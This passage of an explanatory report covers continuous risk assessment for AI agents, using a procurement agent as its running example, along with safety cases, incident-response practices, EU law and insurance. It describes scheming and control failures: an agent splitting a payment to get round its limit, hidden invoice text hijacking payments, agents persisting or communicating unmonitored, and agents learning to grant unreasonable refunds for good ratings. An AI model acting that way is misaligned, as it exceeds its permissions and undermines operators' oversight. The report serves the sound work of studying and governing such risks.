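They tried that other pattern on a task close to the procurement agent's, scoring bids for government contracts. Normally two people score each bid, but in the trial an AI system replaced one of them on 200 synthetic bids. The two human reviewers were inconsistent with each other in 3.0% of cases, and the human and the AI in 2.8%. The result was well within the 5% limit set beforehand, but the difference amounts to less than one bid, so it gives no reason to think the AI improved anything. Consistency is also only a stand-in for safety, because two reviewers can agree on the wrong supplier.

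The more serious weakness of dynamic safety cases is that measurements can test only the premises somebody wrote down. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because doing so would require both awareness of its situation and stealth at the level of top humans, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have both. Six outside reviewers looked for and found severe harm that had required no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

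If the reviewers are right, DeepMind could have measured stealth perfectly every day without finding the fault in its argument. They also objected that the safety case didn't specify what behaviour would make it invalid, even though it relies on models lacking some abilities that developers are trying to improve. Both objections apply to a procurement agent. For example, the premise that the agent is too simple to deceive anyone doesn't rule out honest mistakes, and it may be false for the next model.

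A better way to find a missing premise is to assign someone to look for it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) can continue. 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, the training team replies, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, and OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a discovery might invalidate the safety case. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. A much smaller company could easily copy the dissenting report, since it needs only one sceptical colleague and a few days.

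### The October 2026 incident practices

Incidents test a safety case in ways its authors can't choose. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write "AI". They mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but note that the practices may also apply to deployers.

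They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The classifications below are illustrative.

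| Event involving version 2 | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The agent splits a £1,500 payment in two to get round its £1,000 limit, though nobody asked it to. | Control incident |
| The agent tries to add a supplier to the approved list, and the payment program refuses. | Near-miss |
| Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay a thief. | Cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because an attacker directed the payment |
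| The agent pays an invoice twice because the supplier sent it under two numbers. | Probably neither, because the agent broke no control |

The definition helps developers distinguish an agent that exceeds its limits from one that an outsider has hijacked, since the two need different repairs. A deployer should record all four events anyway, because any of them could show that its risk estimate is wrong. People could also disagree about what counts as "significant", and the agencies list severity scores as a topic for future work.

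Near-misses are particularly useful because they are more common than incidents. If a company has two control incidents one year and one the next, the drop may be luck. A drop from 40 near-misses to 20 is much less likely to be luck, though it could mean that employees are reporting fewer of them.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

1. **Prepare.** Limit the agent's access, give it clear instructions about its task, build ways to stop it quickly, and run drills.
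2. **Detect.** Monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves work and are secure.
3. **Respond.** Collect and analyse evidence, then shut down the unwanted activity.
4. **Recover.** Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
5. **Report.** Coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

Some of the preparation is stricter than ordinary security advice. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and faulty settings. They recommend single-use computing environments, so an agent can't leave anything behind for its next task. They also recommend mapping the ways an agent could keep itself running or communicate without being monitored.

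The recovery stage matters most for re-assessment. Verified containment means establishing that the agent can't repeat the action before restarting it after an incident. Companies are often tempted to skip this check and restart the agent with only an extra sentence in its instructions. After the split payment, for example, the company could program the payment software to add up payments to each supplier, then submit two halves of a £1,500 invoice and confirm that the software refuses the second. The company should also cancel any tasks the agent has scheduled and check the agent's memory.

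Containment is usually easier to verify than good behaviour. A fixed rule that refuses the second payment should do so every time, so a few tests may be enough. If the company relies on the agent to follow a new instruction, the agent could pass 60 repetitions of a test and still fail in nearly 5% of cases.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work, along with an update to NIST's general guidelines on incidents. If version 3 splits a payment because of a model update, it is still unclear who should investigate first.

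### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making continuous assessment a legal duty. For high-risk systems, RGPD's *Article 9*, a copy of the Act's text, describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's lifecycle, with regular review and updating. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and consider what it learns once the system is in use.

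AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Where relevant, the analysis must cover the system's interaction with other AI systems, which makes the requirement especially well suited to agents.

A provider must assess a system's conformity again after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act · Article 72*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives a system a new, high-risk purpose.

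None of these duties for high-risk systems applies in practice yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses, but lawmakers postponed them that July. As amended, RGPD's *Article 113* gives these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as assessing job applicants
- 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under EU product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices

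The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Providers that follow the standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers three months to use it before the first date.

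Even then, the rules for high-risk systems probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary procurement agent, because paying invoices isn't a listed use. But if a manager asks version 2 to use its records to rank the accounts staff by performance, the company may have given it a high-risk purpose and become its provider. Nobody would have installed anything or changed a permission, so the company would catch this only if a changed goal triggers re-assessment.

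The Act's provision for planned modifications also fits agents poorly. Providers of systems that keep learning can describe expected changes in advance, and those changes don't count as substantial modifications. A provider might state that its agent will remember which replies customers liked. That description would also cover the customer-service agents discussed earlier, which learned to grant unreasonable refunds for good ratings. The provider would have planned for the memory but not for what the agent learned from it. In version 3, the change might come from a supplier's agent, about which the provider may have no data.

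Other rules cover the developers of the underlying models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance. These could be based on time, computing power or new abilities such as tool use. Developers who sign the code also agree to update their report on a model when its capabilities or uses change materially, and at least every six months for their most capable models in most circumstances.

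California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar focus. As enacted, it requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months by default.

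A company that builds a payment agent on someone else's model will usually have no duties under the code or SB 53. It may still benefit from them, since it can learn of a change in the model from the developer's published report. But neither requires anyone to test that model with the company's tools and permissions.

### Certification and insurance

A deployer's customers or insurer may require more than the law does where legal requirements are light. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents that could also support insurance. Under the standard's published rules, a certificate lasts a year, and independent testers must repeat the main technical tests at least every three months.

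Testing every three months is much better than testing once before launch, but it can still leave a change untested for months. A customer should ask which version the testers examined and whether the certificate requires new tests after a major change. An insurer could reduce its cover after such a change until the company has completed the new tests.

Insurers also need an estimate of how much they might have to pay. Zhao and colleagues argue that insurers, certifiers and courts need a stated loss, the evidence for it and its uncertainty, and they cite the reinsurer Munich Re on the link between technical checks and the price of cover. In the earlier example, version 2 had a 0.05% chance each year of a £200,000 fraud, so insurance against it should cost £100 a year before expenses and profit. If the company's records can't rule out a chance of 1%, a cautious insurer might charge £2,000.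 The saving on insurance could therefore cover at least part of the cost of keeping good records.

Insurers face a particular problem with agents because a single new attack might work on every customer that uses the same model. Testing each customer repeatedly doesn't solve this. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies against this fraud. If the frauds are independent, it expects one claim every two years and will almost never pay more than five in the same year. But if all the companies use the same model, one attack might cost it £200 million. If that attack has a 0.05% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £100,000 a year in both cases. The insurer therefore needs to know which customers share a model, much as it needs to know which houses stand on the same flood plain.

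### Cost and adoption

The evidence on how much labor and computing continuous risk assessment takes comes mainly from large AI developers. The six people who did the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

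A company with one procurement agent could not justify a review on that scale, which would cost £32,000 at an illustrative £8,000 per person-month. Even if the chance of the £200,000 fraud were 10% a year, the expected loss would be only £20,000. The company would do better to spend some of the money on a daily payment limit and a telephone check, then re-assess only the parts that each trigger reopens. If in a year its staff worked 40 hours on each of two new models, eight on each of six new tools, 12 on each of three incidents and ten on each of four quarterly comparisons, the total would be 204 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. A company with 50 agents would need to share tests and records between them.

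There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many organisations re-assess their agents in any of these ways. The partial evidence isn't encouraging. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises companies on data and cybersecurity, wrote in *Thought for the week* in October that many companies have a well-developed plan for cyber incidents but not many have updated it for AI. That is one practitioner's impression, and his clients may be better prepared than most.

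Developers' published policies are easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 23% for its commitments to monitor whether safeguards keep working. The framework allowed for updates to safety cases and safeguards "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", but the evaluators wanted more detail on what would make an update necessary. The score covers only written commitments, so the company's actual monitoring may be better or worse.
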